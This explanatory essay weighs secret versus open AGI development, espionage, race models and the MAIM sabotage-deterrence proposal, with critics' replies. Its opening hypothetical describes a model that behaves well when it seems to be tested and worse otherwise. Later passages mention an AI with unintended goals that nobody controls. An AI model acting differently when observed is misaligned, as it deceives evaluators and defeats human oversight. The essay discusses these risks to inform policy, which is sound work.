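Suppose Ines notices that the imagined project's newest model behaves well when it seems to be under test and worse at other times. She can tell her managers and a few colleagues, but not an outside scientist or a member of parliament. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of those colleagues, a rival government may learn of the problem before her own parliament does.

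Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the Chinese government will find out what American AI developers are doing in secret, whether or not the American public does. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from Stalin.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

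Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that developers now announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to automate their own research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

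A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the president to be in the group, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who had already approved it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

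He thinks the most likely result is an AI that is more capable than humans and has different goals from the ones its developers intended, while the people in charge believe it is safe. Even if they get its goals right, they could use it to take over the government.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would cause a race that the most reckless developer would win. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He has also become more worried that even well-meaning people would abuse great power. He says he isn't confident in these views and is even less confident in his policy proposals.

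He wants developers to publish how capable their internal models are, along with a "safety case" explaining why they believe the models are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, but the weights would stay secret. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for dangerous behaviour.

These proposals would disclose a project's existence and progress but keep its weights secret. Its methods would be harder to keep secret, because a detailed safety case might reveal some of them. The outside researchers are another risk, since at the rate of spying at Los Alamos, 10,000 people would produce about eight spies a year. These spies couldn't copy the weights, but they could collect the model's answers for distillation unless the developer limited how many questions they asked.

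### The case for keeping the secret

The best argument for secrecy is Zabel and Muehlhauser's point that a developer with a secure lead has time to be careful. A developer that is six months ahead could spend four months on safety tests and still be ahead, but not if a rival steals its methods and cuts the lead to two months. Announcing a breakthrough, as OpenAI did with o1, can also shorten a lead.

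Secrecy could also prevent panic. If a dangerous AI becomes known before anyone has a plan, the public may demand hasty measures, and a frightened foreign government might attack. A few months of secrecy would give officials time to prepare.

Most of these benefits depend on keeping the secret from rival states. If a rival already knows how far the project has got, hiding its progress from the public can still prevent panic at home, but it won't stop the rival from racing or attacking. Keeping the methods secret would still protect the project's lead. In either case, the people in charge might use the extra months to build a more powerful model instead of making the current one safe.

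### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how knowledge about rivals affects safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

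A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, and in those cases it would face a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005, cancelling the gain.

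If each team knows only its own capability level, it sets its safety level at half its capability level. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it would probably lose otherwise.

If both teams know both capabilities, how safe the leader can be depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.2. The rival gets nothing from losing, so it would give up all its precautions for a chance to win, leaving it with a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.3. At 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%.

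| What the teams know | Risk if capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 | Risk if capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3 | Average over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's capability therefore makes the race safer if the rival is far behind and more dangerous if it is close. In this example, it raises the risk on average. The increase is larger if skill matters more relative to cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, the average risk is 8% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know both. At lower enmity, knowing both can reduce the average risk instead. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, it falls from 78% to 67%.

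Armstrong and colleagues did not include spies in their model, but its rules can be used to work out what a theft could do. Suppose a team with a capability of 0.3 steals enough methods to raise it to 1.2. If the leader finds out, it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 70%. If the leader doesn't notice, it keeps its safety at 1 and scores 0.5. The thief can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the risk is about 30%. In this example, the theft is more dangerous if the leader discovers it.

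### What changes when luck matters

In that race the team with the higher score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the team with the lower score a chance too. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that state 1 wins is:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

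Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. Suppose two states are equally capable and one cuts its safety by 0.1. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52%. If *m* is 10, the chance rises to 73%, and if *m* is 100, the state is almost certain to win. When *m* is low, luck mostly decides the race, so states have little reason to cut corners on safety.

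Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous when decisiveness and enmity are both high, but safer when decisiveness is lower. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, the effect reversed at a decisiveness (*m*) of 6. As luck grows more important, two close rivals who know each other's capabilities become much more careful. When capabilities are private, states that know they are weak stay reckless for longer. The earlier result is a special case of the newer model, in which *m* is infinite.

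Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If they are right, spying on a rival's progress may make a race less dangerous early on and more dangerous near the end. Nobody can measure decisiveness for AI, and the people who run a project have an incentive to believe that a little more effort will decide the race.

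In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, revealed a real but narrow lead in space, and the United States sped up its satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

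These cases show that the effects are plausible, but they don't test the theory, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. They also involve bluffing and prestige, which the model leaves out. For espionage, a more important gap is that both sides in the model have the same kind of information. A state with good spies may know how far its rival has progressed while the rival knows nothing about that state's progress.

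Theft can also change whether a lagging state uses a dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not deploy such a technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stolen methods could let it catch up.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

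A state that discovers a rival's AI project can also try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They call this proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

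States may fear that one state will be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a state might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that this would require several demanding technical conditions. But rivals who feared for their survival might start a preventive conflict without waiting to see whether those conditions were met.

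Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or the secret corruption of a model's training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) ranks the destruction of data centers and chip supply chains as the most severe step. Ideally, the threat alone would make states avoid provocative projects. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter AI research done entirely by AI, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They fear it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, or produce an AI that nobody controls.

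A state can deter rivals by threatening sabotage only if it knows which projects to threaten and when, so developers must fail to keep their projects' existence and progress secret. Spies don't need to obtain methods or weights for this, but a spy with enough access to watch a training run can often copy files as well. If a developer tightens security to prevent theft, it may also block reports that would have reassured a nervous rival.

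In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold mainly objects that deterrence depends on seeing rivals' progress, which is hard to do. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter more and is harder to see. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, at several sites at once. A state may therefore miss the project that matters, or attack a data center that was only serving customers.

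Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose an intelligence service checks foreign projects 1,000 times, and in 20 of these cases the project is about to automate its research. The service correctly raises the alarm in 18 of the 20, but also raises it in 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack the wrong project. These numbers are invented, but they show why states would want inspections or further evidence before attacking.

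Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that their proposal, MAIM, would reduce it through communication and inspections. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Because the visibility problem exists with or without MAIM, MAIM's advantage over an ordinary race depends heavily on inspections, which rivals would have to agree to.

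Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that there is no obvious point at which to attack, because a developer can automate its research one task at a time, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work too. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and rivals still seem reluctant to test it. But the last step towards automated research may be harder to notice than a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid, since it could happen on the same chips as the step before it.

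The threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk that bombing an American data center would start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage works even if nobody knows who did it, since the project still stops. This reply applies to a covert cyberattack but not to a missile. Anonymity also conflicts with another part of their plan, in which small attacks warn the victim that it has gone too far, because the victim might mistake the sabotage for an accident.

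A state might also decide that it has nothing to lose by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. A state loses its project whether it gives in or is successfully sabotaged, so if sabotage works 80% of the time, racing still offers a one in five chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that racing would also mean paying for expensive defences and facing further escalation, and that refusing all inspections would reveal hostile intentions. These drawbacks could slow a determined state and persuade a hesitant one not to race, but the objection still stands for a state that believes its survival depends on winning.

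*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence is different. Suppose a surprise nuclear attack has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons, that retaliation would do damage *D*, and that the attack itself costs *I*. The attack is worthwhile only if the value of victory is greater than:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If π is 10%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, victory has to be worth more than 910. Without retaliation, the threshold would be only 10. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race can't retaliate, because the winner dominates it completely. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM isn't based on retaliation, since it aims to stop the project before anyone wins. Their proposal therefore has to work before the race is won, whereas a nuclear state can deter an attack by being able to retaliate afterwards.

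Stealing a rival's AI may be less dangerous than destroying it. Wildeford and Delaney note that China might keep up by copying American models, and a defender of MAIM commented under their article that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. If so, poorly secured weights could make a preventive war less likely, but the theft would also give another government a dangerous system.

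Two of the RAND critics have since proposed ways to make losing the race less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter attacks. A state that could withstand a rival's head start would have less reason to attack because of an uncertain report. Unlike MAIM, resilience doesn't require anyone to know exactly how far a rival has got, although it would be hard to prepare for abilities that no AI has yet shown.

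### Four ways to develop AI

A state can organise AI development in several ways, and they depend on different secrets.

| Choice | Secrets it relies on | If a rival already has them |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised closed project | Methods and weights, and sometimes existence and progress | The rival may have most of the country's best work, and may race or threaten sabotage |
| Hardened private developers | Methods and weights | Better security protects only future work |
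| Declared projects under mutual verification | Methods and weights, but not existence or progress | Inspections can continue, but the rival needs fewer chips for a hidden project |
| Open publication | None | There is nothing left to steal |

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Merging US developers could reduce competition among them. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of 67% for five teams that know each other's capabilities, compared with 42% for two, assuming an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. But a merger that alarms a foreign government could increase enmity or bring new competitors into the race.

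A centralised project would also put most of the country's methods in one place, so strict compartmentation would matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise such projects and consider it implausible that security could stop state espionage. If they are right about security, a government that centralises AI should prepare for theft from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a unit to plan responses to stolen weights, foreign breakthroughs and threats of attack. It takes no position on whether the United States should centralise.

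Her other proposals would partly answer Kokotajlo's objections. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of new models, and staff could stop work in an emergency or dissent through a protected channel. Ines could then report the model's behaviour to someone with the authority to act on it. Congress would have to know about the project to create the board, but the methods and weights could stay secret.

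A state can instead require private developers to protect their methods and weights and leave them to compete, which avoids giving all the technology to one organisation. If a foreign intelligence service has already stolen a model, stronger security can still protect the next one. But the government should stop treating safeguards on the public version as a limit on what the thief can do. It could give hospitals, power companies and software makers early access to the same model, so they can look for weaknesses the thief may already be looking for. Developers would still race one another, and some would try to weaken security rules that slowed them down.

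Under mutual verification, states would declare their large projects and let others check them. Inspectors need to know how many chips a project uses and for what kind of work, but not its training methods. Stolen methods would make verification harder by reducing the number of chips a project needs. If they reduced the required computing by a factor of eight, the imagined project's large run would need about 18,000 H100s instead of 145,000, and inspectors might miss a hidden site of that size.

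Theft can also remove a reason for the weaker state to sign an agreement. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the weaker state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the weaker state has already stolen those discoveries, the leader can't offer them in exchange. The leader could still offer chips or access to a finished model, which are harder to steal by spying or can be cut off later.

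Verification also needs some way to punish cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could provide this, and that rivals who can already see and damage each other's projects would have a reason to agree on inspections. Until they agree, the same abilities could lead one of them to attack because of a mistake. Kokotajlo's reporting requirements could be a modest start, because a government can introduce them without waiting for a treaty.

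Open publication makes espionage against the published work pointless. It also lets scientists everywhere examine the AI model for faults and keeps a small group from having sole access to it. But it removes the leader's advantage, and two close rivals with high enmity are the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. The closeness of the rivals adds less danger if luck matters a great deal or enmity is low.

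If a foreign state steals a developer's model, the developer still has good reason to keep the weights secret from everyone else. Suppose Beijing has copied a model that could help someone design a virus. One more government can now misuse it, but that government has its own reasons to keep the model away from terrorists. If the developer then publishes the weights, terrorists can use them too, and nobody can withdraw the weights after discovering that they are dangerous.
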